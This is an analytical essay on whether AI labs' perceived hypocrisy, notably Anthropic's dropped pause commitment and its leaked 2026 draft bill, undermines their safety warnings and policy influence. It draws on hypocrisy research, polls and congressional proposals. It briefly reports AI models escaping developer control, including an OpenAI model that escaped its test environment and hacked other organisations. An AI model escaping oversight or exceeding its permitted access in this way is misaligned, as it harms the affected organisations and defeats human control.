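A lab can also be hypocritical without having promised anything. Oliver Habryka's revelation that Anthropic had used exit agreements like OpenAI's didn't expose a broken pledge, but it did show that people who considered Anthropic the more principled company had been giving it credit it hadn't earned. Breaking a promise isn't hypocritical if the lab says so and stops taking credit for the promise. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, a philosophical account, separates hypocrisy from weakness of will, changes of mind and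 culpable ignorance. Anthropic presented the withdrawal of its pause commitment as a change of mind, which is a reasonable answer to the charge of hypocrisy, even if it doesn't excuse the broken promise.

### Why people resent hypocrites

Someone who condemns an offence implies that they don't commit it. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposes that people dislike hypocrites because they feel deceived by this false implication, rather than because hypocrites are inconsistent, lack self-control or knowingly do wrong.

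The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five online studies that tested this false-signalling account. In the first, 619 participants read stories about people such as a student who might have cheated on a chemistry exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the offence, but only if they had no information about the character's own behaviour. In the second study, condemning an offence improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that."

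The third study compared hypocrites with liars. One character condemned downloading music illegally and another denied doing it, and both then did it. On a sliding scale of how good, honest and likeable the characters were, hypocrites averaged about 32 and liars 36, a gap small enough that it takes a large sample to detect. Both scored well below people who had broken the rule without saying anything, who averaged 45.

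In the fourth study, some characters condemned an offence and admitted that they sometimes committed it themselves. Participants judged these "honest hypocrites" no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The fifth study showed that the admission has to be about the condemned offence, because confessing to an unrelated one of equal seriousness did not help.

The characters in these stories hid what they did, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI openly build frontier models. Their warnings about AI can still mislead people about how they build it, for instance by suggesting that a lab is more careful than its rivals or readier to stop. The false-signalling account therefore predicts that people will resent a lab's open commercial activity less than conduct that contradicts its image, such as quietly weakening a security standard.

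In *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020) proposed an alternative to this theory, arguing that people can see hypocrisy without any false signal if someone merely feels more virtuous than their behavior merits. If they are right, a lab can be completely open about what it does and still strike people as hypocritical.

### Climate researchers and their electricity bills

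Shahzeen Attari, who studies energy use at Indiana University, told Grist that an audience member at one of her talks asked whether she had flown to the conference. She and two colleagues at Columbia University later tested whether an advocate's own behavior affects an audience. In two large online surveys, described in Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016), Americans read about a climate researcher who advised people to save energy. They found the researcher much less credible, and were less inclined to follow the advice, if they read that the researcher used a lot of energy. This was true whether or not they cared about climate change.

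*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019), the same team's next paper, tested whether the damage extended to support for policies. In the study, 3,646 Americans read about a talk in which a distinguished researcher advised the audience to fly less and save energy at home, then recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Afterward, someone asked about the researcher's own home. Some participants read that he had a modest house, efficient appliances and green electricity, while others read that he had a large house with a high energy bill and had done nothing about it.

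On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the thrifty researcher averaged 0.51 and the wasteful one 0.07, a gap of more than a fifth of the scale. For five of the six policies, the wasteful researcher's policy lost only about 0.2 points of support on a five-point scale, or about a twentieth of the scale's range. Support for renewable energy, the most popular policy, fell by 0.07 points, which is too little to distinguish from no effect.

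Even the fall in credibility comes partly from how the researchers measured it. One of the scale's six statements was that the researcher in the story behaved consistently with his advice, and a participant who disagreed was only repeating a fact from the story. Participants who thought him credible were also far more likely to support his policy, but people who already want a carbon tax may see anyone who proposes one as more credible.

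The small fall in support still matters for AI labs. A researcher who wastes energy is being inconsistent when they tell other people to save it, but they can consistently support a carbon tax that they would have to pay too. Participants became less supportive anyway. A lab that says it would gladly slow down if the law made everyone slow down is in the same position as that researcher, and it shouldn't expect audiences to respect the distinction.

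Attari and colleagues also tested whether a change in behavior would repair the damage. In a separate survey, 1,772 people read about a researcher who had flown a lot or wasted energy at home, and who had since cut back completely, partly, or not at all. Even partial reform raised his credibility to about the level of a researcher who had never been wasteful. Participants' intentions to save energy recovered too. But the survey did not measure support for policies, so it is unknown whether reform restores that. The researchers also did not follow participants over time.

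These results come mostly from questionnaires about a fictional man. Research on solar power campaigns offers some evidence about real behavior. Sparkman (2020) notes that advocates without panels of their own were less credible and persuaded fewer of their neighbors to install them.

The comparison with AI fails in an important way because a frontier lab could itself cause the disaster it warns about, while a climate researcher's house has no noticeable effect on the climate. People may therefore react more strongly to the lab. Insulating an attic is also much cheaper than stopping the training of frontier models, so the result on partial reform is encouraging. It suggests that a lab might recover much of its credibility by accepting a serious limit on its work without leaving the business.

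### When opponents point out the mismatch

Opponents can answer a criticism by pointing to a mismatch between the critic's words and conduct. Diplomats call this whataboutism, and Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2024), an interview with two political scientists who study it, summarizes it as "But what about this other thing YOU did?" Their paper, *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (Chow and Levin, 2024), reports survey experiments in which Americans saw foreign governments respond to US criticism by accusing the United States of similar faults. These replies reduced Americans' approval of their own government's position and their support for punishing the other country.

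Chow and Levin found that accusations worked better when they concerned recent misdeeds similar to the one under discussion. The identity of the accusing country made no significant difference, and American attempts to answer the accusations often failed.

If the same holds for AI, Anthropic can't count on people dismissing an accusation, such as Yann LeCun's when he worked for Meta, because it comes from a competitor. The most damaging reply to a call for mandatory pauses would probably be that Anthropic dropped its own, since that example is recent and similar. A denial like the one Dario Amodei gave David Sacks might not repair much of the damage.

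But the foreign policy experiments concerned one country's right to punish another, and a country can reasonably seem to have lost that right if it has done the same thing itself. Anyone is entitled to report that a model can break into a hospital's computers, because that is a factual claim. The experiments' findings therefore apply better to a lab's demands on its rivals than to its evidence about danger.

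People may also reject a message first and accuse the messenger of hypocrisy afterward. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* proposes that people mostly accuse others of hypocrisy when they feel threatened by a message and want help rejecting it. For example, a technology investor may reject a lab's warning out of fear of regulation, and only then bring up the lab's conduct. In that case, a perfect record would not have made the lab more persuasive to the investor, though it would have given the investor fewer criticisms to repeat to others.

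### Warnings from AI executives

Nobody appears to have published a randomized experiment in 2025 or 2026 on whether people believe a warning about AI less when an AI executive gives it. The closest evidence comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, focus group members register their reactions to a script as they listen. In the first round, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

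For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organizations, including Hugging Face. This was much more persuasive, and many listeners, most of whom had never heard of the incident, were horrified. The result doesn't show that the executives had been putting people off, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for instance by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction. A real event would also probably be more persuasive than a prediction from even the most trusted scientist in the country.

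The executives' message may also have been part of the problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children were the strongest. Conservatives who were unmoved by Musk, Altman and Amodei might have responded the same way to anyone who talked about catastrophe.

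National polls suggest that people can accept the warning without trusting the companies. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI leaders' claims that the technology could destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards. Yet Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

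AI labs have spent years warning about AI while building it, and 64% of Americans think the technology is developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). If hypocrisy were enough to discredit the message, that number should be much lower. Some of the worry surely comes from films, news of hacking incidents, or fear of losing a job, and we can't tell from a poll how worried Americans would be if lab executives had shown more restraint.

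### Candor, lapsed promises and silence

A lab can admit that it is in a race it dislikes. Anthropic came close in its 2023 essay on its core views, where it conceded that its research might hasten the release of dangerous technology. On the false-signalling account, people should judge such a lab no more harshly than a competitor that does the same things and says nothing. But Jordan and colleagues found that honest hypocrites were judged no better than silent offenders either. That would not be enough for Anthropic, which needs lawmakers to believe it more than they believe its rivals.

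Effron and colleagues' theory is less favorable to the candid lab. They cite evidence that people accept moral advice more readily from someone who has suffered for the behavior in question than from someone who has profited from it, and Anthropic has earned a great deal from frontier models. Expressing regret can also raise expectations. *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another*, a study of guilt and shame, notes that people expect moral improvement from someone who publicly states a standard after breaking it. A lab that deplores the race every year while continuing to train bigger models will keep disappointing them.

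A lab that claims restraint and then drops it will probably lose more trust than one that acts without restraint first and claims it later. The research that Effron and colleagues review suggests that people see more hypocrisy when a statement comes before the behavior that contradicts it. Companies that violate a social responsibility policy they already have look more hypocritical than companies that adopt one after behaving badly. People also see more hypocrisy in a leader who abandons a moral position than in one who abandons a practical one. Anthropic published its pause commitment years before dropping it and presented the commitment as a matter of responsibility.

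Loyal supporters may not help much, either. In a study of political leaders that Effron and colleagues describe, supporters excused a leader who did wrong first and preached afterward, because they saw a change of heart. When the leader preached first, supporters and opponents both inferred hypocrisy. Anthropic's admirers may be less forgiving than the research on nuclear power and prior attitudes suggests. Announcing the new policy openly ended the false signal, but it could not undo the gains in recruits and goodwill that the old policy had brought.

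A lab that never claimed special restraint has sent no false signal, so people can judge it only by its actions. No frontier lab fits this description perfectly. Meta came close, since its chief scientist spent years dismissing talk of catastrophe, but it did sign the White House commitments.

An organization that tries to meet a standard and falls short can therefore damage its reputation more than one that never claimed to meet it. Effron and colleagues report that, among companies caught backdating stock options, share prices fell further at those with earlier initiatives on good corporate governance than at those whose initiatives concerned something else. Firms that have earned an environmental certificate may conceal it if they also do environmental damage, evidently because some anticipate this risk.

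A simple calculation shows when a claim is worth the risk. Suppose that, compared with silence, claiming restraint and keeping to it raises a lab's standing by *g*, and claiming it and failing lowers its standing by *l*. If *k* is the probability that the lab keeps to it, the claim pays on average only if

$$k > \frac{l}{g + l}$$

If breaking a promise hurts a lab's reputation three times as much as keeping it helps, the lab should be more than 75% sure it can keep a promise before making it. Few labs could honestly have been that sure in 2023 about a promise governing models that did not exist yet. But a lab that promises nothing has less reason to prepare safeguards, as Holden Karnofsky's account of the work on jailbreaks suggests. The reader who complained that people punished Anthropic more than OpenAI had found a real defect in how reputation works. People who want labs to try should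 judge a lab that fell short against labs that never tried, as well as against its own promises.

Labs can try to avoid looking hypocritical by making modest claims full of conditions, but a lab that says "we will pause unless our rivals are reckless" may sound evasive next to one that simply says "we will pause." Huppert and colleagues (2023), in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, studied the social penalties for taking realistic, flexible positions on honesty, and found that communicators, including US government officials, anticipated those penalties. They suggest that this helps explain why hypocrisy persists.

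The calculation also assumes that somebody notices when a lab fails to do what it claimed. Effron and colleagues describe a study in which shareholders rewarded companies for announcing governance reforms whether or not the companies carried them out. If audiences never check, a lab gains from a safety claim either way, and insincere labs have the least reason to hesitate before making one.

### Whether a hypocrite's warning is evidence

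A lab's hypocrisy doesn't make its warnings false. Attari raises this point against her own findings in Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, where she writes that she would take a smoker's advice to quit if the argument held up. *Hufflepuff Cynicism on Hypocrisy*, a LessWrong essay, adds that people who dismiss advice because the adviser ignores it miss a lot of useful advice, since someone's best idea of what to do needn't match what they already do.

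This is a good reply to anyone who can assess the argument. Most people can't assess a claim about what an unreleased model can do, so they have to consider whether the speaker believes it. The speaker's conduct is relevant to that, just as a broken promise is relevant to a lab's sincerity.

Anthropic's stated reason for building frontier models is that others will do so anyway. If that reason is plausible, the fact that the company builds them is weak evidence about its sincerity, because an executive who believed in the danger might build them just as one who didn't would. Better evidence would be something a believer is more likely to do, such as Amodei's request that the government have the power to block model releases, including Anthropic's.

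Critics who accuse the labs of hypocrisy often combine two charges that can't both be true of the same executive. They say he invents the danger to sell his product or hobble his competitors, which would be a reason to discount his warning. They also say he knows the danger is real and creates it anyway, which would be a reason to take the warning seriously and keep him from controlling the technology. Polls suggest that most Americans have reached roughly that second conclusion.

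### An experiment on AI warnings

To test whether hypocrisy damages the message, researchers would have to keep the warning the same and change only what people are told about its source. Every participant would read that a new model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power grids. (A warning about extinction would work poorly because so many people reject it from any source.) One group would read that the warning came from an independent evaluator with nothing to sell. Each of the other four groups would read that it came from a lab that had either admitted to being in a race it disliked, promised restraint and dropped the promise, promised restraint and kept the promise, or never promised anything.

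The researchers should then ask separately how likely participants think such an attack is, how much they trust the source, and whether they support a law requiring outside tests. They should also offer to send a message about the law to each participant's representative, since agreeing with a survey takes no effort. Attari and colleagues had about 300 people for each version of their story, which was barely enough to detect a change of 0.2 points in policy support. Five groups of that size would require 1,500 people, and detecting an effect half as large would require about 6,000.

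Two more groups of participants would help decide between the theories of hypocrisy. Both would read about a lab that admits it is in a race it dislikes, but in one group's version the lab also gives up a profitable product to slow the race. If people resent only false signals, they should find the two labs equally free of hypocrisy, since both told the truth. If they resent undeserved moral benefits, they should think better of the lab that gave up the product.

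The most useful comparison is between the lab that dropped its promise and the lab that never made one. If participants trust the first lab less but are just as worried about the power grid, safety advocates can criticize a lab's record without weakening the case for regulation. If they are also less worried, advocates who publicize a lab's broken promises will need evidence of the danger that doesn't rely on the lab's word.

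## Does credibility change what lawmakers do?

A lab can convince legislators that AI is dangerous and still not get a law, because somebody has to draft the bill, find time for it and gather the votes. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Senators' proposals ranged from a kill switch to a ban on superintelligence, and *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. It is not obvious that more trust in Anthropic would have made time for these votes.

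### What lobbyists give legislators

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that legislators have more goals than they have time to pursue. A lobbyist gives an ally research, political intelligence and drafting help, which lets the ally get further with a goal they share. Hall and Deardorff compared this help to a matching grant. They thought the usual pictures of lobbyists, as buying votes or changing minds, didn't explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them.

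Suppose each step forward on an AI bill takes an office 20 hours of staff time. If a lab's policy team does half the work, the office spends only 10 hours per step, so 200 hours will cover 20 steps instead of 10. The legislator may then work on AI more because progress takes less staff time, even though her views on AI have not changed.

Credibility matters here because she may need to check the lab's work. If a step takes *c* hours, the lab does a share *s* of it, and checking the lab's part takes *v* hours, the step costs the office

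$$(1-s)\,c + v$$

In the example, the lab's help saves no time once checking it takes 10 hours. A lab that loses its allies' trust may therefore keep their votes but no longer help write their bills.

Access matters too, and an organization can get it without being believed. In a 2016 field experiment, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its local members, all of whom were campaign donors. When the request described the visitors as constituents, 2.4% of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or chief of staff, compared with 12.5% when it described them as donors. The experiment measured who got a meeting, so it doesn't show whether donors changed anyone's vote.

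*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists still knew about policy, so clients must have been paying partly for their relationship with the senator. That relationship may have included trust, but it was trust in one person, and an AI company can't count on the same trust from all 535 members of Congress.

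### When officials discount a source

Two experiments with local politicians suggest that officials judge information partly by whether it fits their views and who is associated with it. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (2017), Daniel Butler and colleagues described other cities' zoning and home foreclosure policies to American municipal officials and offered them more information. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to learn about it. They were less reluctant if the description emphasized that the policy had worked, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. Even officials who would normally favor the policy were less interested if it came from the other party.

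More evidence doesn't necessarily persuade lawmakers. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), by Martin Baekgaard and colleagues, tested how 954 Danish politicians interpreted information. The politicians tended to misread it when it contradicted their views. Additional evidence increased this bias, although the researchers had expected the opposite. If members of Congress are similar, a fifth alarming test result from a lab will do little to persuade an official who dismissed the first four, and a Republican mayor whose city was hacked might do more.

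A lab's credibility is most likely to change the votes of undecided legislators. Suppose each legislator supports a safety bill if she thinks the chance of a serious AI disaster is above her own threshold, and all of them initially estimate that chance at 40%. A lab's warning raises the estimate to 60% if they trust the lab, but only to 45% if they don't. A legislator with a threshold of 50% will then vote yes only if she trusts the lab. Trust won't change the vote of an ally with a threshold of 20%, who will vote yes, or of someone whose party leaders or donors would punish a yes vote, who might have a threshold of 90% and will vote no. Illinois representatives passed their AI law without a single vote against it, so it is unlikely that any lab's credibility decided the result, though it may have affected what the law contained.

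Some insiders' warnings have reached Congress. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a resigning Anthropic researcher's warning had shaken some lawmakers. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The bill would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how well AI systems can develop their own successors.

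The sponsors themselves say the warning led to the bill, which is unusually good evidence that it did. But the signers included chief executives and chief scientists, so legislators may have responded to their rank or numbers as much as to their credibility. Monitoring is also one of the easiest things for a legislator to agree to.

### The bill Anthropic drafted

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft was a legislative subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense, because Anthropic had done work that the offices would otherwise have done.

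Anthropic had published the framework behind the draft in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and to fine developers in proportion to their global revenue. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald reported that Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance, but in October the loudest critics complained that its rules were too weak.

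Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The word "imminent" made this standard narrower than the June framework's "significant risk."

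TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) put the threshold in its headline, but the figures were not unusual. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives in July. It used the same figures and also required the risk to be imminent, but it covered more kinds of danger than Anthropic's proposal, including chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The two proposals differed more in who could act and how fast.

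| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies blocking a model | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures |
| Who decides | A federal court, after the Commerce Department petitions it | The Commerce Secretary |
| During the dispute | The model stays available until the court acts | The model stops as soon as the developer receives the order |
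| Outside evaluators | Register with the department and certify themselves | Need a license and must show independence from the industry |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overrides state rules on the same three subjects |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review the order until the secretary made it final. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding. A developer that ignored an order would risk fines of up to $10 million a day.

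Anthropic's draft put the burden on the government much earlier. The department would have to make its own detailed case to a court, separate from an evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. According to Hashim, the court would also have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

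Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it even harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. It would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, and give the federal government a power it might find hard to use. If he was right, the company had circulated a bill that would weaken the power to block dangerous models, even though it had asked for that power.

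The draft let labs pay their evaluators, provided that the payment did not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act also let developers pay for their yearly compliance audits. The critics' stronger objection was that the draft set no standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators a reason to resist that kind of competition, because they could lose their licenses if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

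Hashim thought the draft's rigidity made all of this worse, because the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counted as a safe model, and states could not fill the gap. He conceded that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some places, such as its rules on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. But he considered it indefensible to lock in rules that only Congress could strengthen when one of Anthropic's founders thought AI might be fully improving itself within a year.

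The FRONTIER Act's protections were also weak. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute analysis, only the evaluators of about five very large developers would have to refer an imminent danger to the secretary, and the secretary would not have to act. The analysis also warned that if a court struck down the bill's transparency rules, its ban on similar state rules could survive. Some of what angered people about Anthropic's draft was therefore already in the bill they preferred.

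### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic at first stood by the draft. A spokesperson told Politico that it "represents the proposals" in the June framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days, the company "found itself on the defensive", Gold wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026).

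Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then gave a more conciliatory account. He said the company had shared the draft with a few offices that wanted to see its framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the section on preemption, which he called "not precise enough", to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He defended a role for the courts because the government could abuse a power to halt models, but agreed that the standard could not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He said it was probably time to reconsider the risk threshold, which came from California law.

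Cimino conceded much of the critics' case, but Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argued that by circulating such a bill as late as September, Anthropic had shown it would accept a compromise he now found unacceptable. Cimino had compared the court procedure to the way urgent workplace and chemical hazards are handled. Mowshowitz answered that those dangers are limited and can be weighed against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward.

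Zvi also thought Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether it could enforce them on everyone. The company had reason to be afraid after its fight with the Pentagon. In August, five Democratic senators had complained about the administration's unpredictable oversight of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). Zvi called the government's intervention over Claude Fable 5 terrible and ad hoc.

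This fear justifies limits on the government's power, but it doesn't require letting a dangerous model run until a judge acts. The FRONTIER Act instead protected companies by requiring written reasons and a prompt hearing, and by making its procedure the only one any federal official, including the president, could use to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic could have asked for stronger protections of that kind, such as a court review within a few days of an emergency order.

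Amodei made the fullest admission in early December, in the reply to Charlie Bullock that 凤凰网 translated. He said that congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative form, and that he had told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious. He said the company should not have packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill and that the text was too broad on preemption, and he took responsibility for both mistakes. He had not read the text, and wrote that for a serious attempt to pass a law he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington discussing it, as he had with SB 1047.

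Amodei called the draft less than a first draft and not even the start of a negotiation. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on its policies. He also wrote that in every setting Anthropic advocates exactly what it has published, but he had just acknowledged that the text went too far on preemption, and Cimino had promised to bring it closer to the framework. He may have been describing the company's intentions accurately, but congressional staff had only the text to judge by.

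Amodei presented the errors as failures of execution, and research by Kim and colleagues suggests that an apology can repair trust after that kind of failure. Critics who thought Anthropic was protecting its business saw a failure of integrity and had less reason to accept the apology. Even a congressional aide who believed Amodei would have learned that Anthropic might send Congress a bill its chief executive hadn't read. The aide would then have to check the company's drafting more carefully, which would make its help less valuable.

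### What Congress proposed next

By December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act was the least prescriptive and had no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined it, though Trahan said they were still talking. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would rely on independent organizations for evaluations.

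The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, went furthest of the three proposals. Maloy was the only Republican behind any of them. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues considered this delay the draft's biggest problem.

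None of the three would override stronger state laws, which was a large change in six months. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their July bill would have overridden a narrower set with no end date. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, praised it for offering uniform standards instead of "a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Anthropic's position on preemption was therefore fairly close to that of a bipartisan bill in the summer, but looked much weaker by the end of the year.

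This sequence of events does not establish whether the leak discredited Anthropic's approach, cost it influence, or cleared the way for tougher bills, because other events could also explain the bills. Models had escaped their developers' control over the summer, and employees had warned of disaster. Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on November 19, according to Targeted News Service, about a month after the leak but also just after an election that changed who would control Congress.

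Democrats won both houses by wide margins in the November midterms and will take over in January 2027. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda and lead to hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly and those favoring safety had done well. Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

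If that analysis is right, a shift in party control that had little to do with AI did more for AI regulation than any lab's reputation could have. The new majority may also need Anthropic less. A lab's endorsement is most valuable to legislators who are short of votes or afraid of looking hostile to business, and a party with wide margins has less reason to worry about either. The majority would still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto, and Anthropic's poor relations with the administration could limit how much it can help win them.

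There is also some evidence that Anthropic's ideas stayed influential even though its draft did not. The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside companies, as Amodei had urged in September, and would let the government limit the pace of development, which he had also written about. But the employees' statement called for something similar, and other people had wanted both measures for years, so nobody can tell from the bill's text where the sponsors got them.

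Amodei has made Anthropic's future conduct easier to judge. He told Charlie Bullock that the company would support internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and blocking releases on safety grounds. He also said federal law should mostly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that Anthropic would support bills or seek to amend them according to how well they matched these ideas. The SAFE AI Act matches several of them, so lawmakers can watch whether the company helps to pass it or mainly asks for exceptions.

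### Distrust and the demand for regulation

The leak may not have made regulation less likely, even if it damaged Anthropic's credibility. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analyzed a nationally representative 2023 survey of Americans. People who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, while people who saw greater risks, or trusted the government more, were more inclined to support them. The restrictions ranged from slowing AI development to banning some advanced systems.

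The survey is old for this subject, and it shows only that these attitudes are correlated. Dislike of AI may lead someone both to distrust the companies and to want regulation. But other research has also linked distrust to regulation. Bullock and colleagues cite studies in which people who distrusted industry were more supportive of limits on fossil fuels. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Philippe Aghion and three other economists found that countries where people trusted each other less had more government regulation. They argued that distrust makes people want regulation even when they think their government is corrupt.

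The 2026 Gallup and Quinnipiac polls fit this pattern, finding little trust in businesses' use of AI and strong support for safety standards. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll for Transformer which found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. These polls asked different people different questions, so they can't show that the same individuals hold both views.

In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and about as many had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. People who distrust both might accept weak regulation as better than none, or they might expect a new agency to make things worse. Bullock and colleagues found that people with lower trust in government were less supportive of regulation, which suggests that the second reaction is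 common enough to matter.

The effect of distrust also depends on how advocates argue for a law. If they ask Congress to act because Anthropic says its next model is dangerous, any doubt about Anthropic weakens their case. But Anthropic's broken promises and careless drafting support the argument that nobody should have to take a lab's word about its own models. The three December proposals mostly rely on this second argument, since all three would have somebody other than the developer assess its models.

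Legislators who distrust every lab still need technical advice to write the details of a law, and if they ignore what the labs tell them, they may pass a strict law that works badly. Distrust of the labs probably strengthens public support for regulation but makes good regulation harder to write, unless organizations such as METR can supply that advice.

### How to measure lost influence

Researchers could test directly whether Congress discounts what Anthropic says by showing congressional aides the same memo about a dangerous model, attributed at random to Anthropic, OpenAI, METR or a university. They could then ask the aides whether they would brief their member on it or check it with someone else. *More than Mere Access* (2023), an experiment by Alexander Furnas and colleagues on moneyed interests and the information they provide to Congress, offers a starting point. Some aides should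 also read about the leaked draft before they see the memo, to show whether that episode changes how they respond.

The size of Congress limits what such an experiment could find. Even if one aide from each of the 535 members' offices took part, a comparison of two versions could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more in the share of aides who would use the memo. Many offices would refuse, and testing four sources would make each group smaller, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate loss of credibility.

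To measure influence on actual laws, researchers would need a list of what each lab asked for and what legislators adopted. Let *A* be the share of Anthropic's requests that legislators adopted and *B* the share for other labs, before and after October 2026. The estimated effect of the leak is

$$(A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

If Anthropic's share fell from 40% to 25% while the other labs' fell from 30% to 25%, the estimated loss would be 10 percentage points. Subtracting the other labs' decline removes changes that affected all labs equally, such as a general turn against the industry after the election. It would not remove the effect of Anthropic asking for different things after the leak, so independent readers would have to rate how ambitious each request was without knowing who made it.

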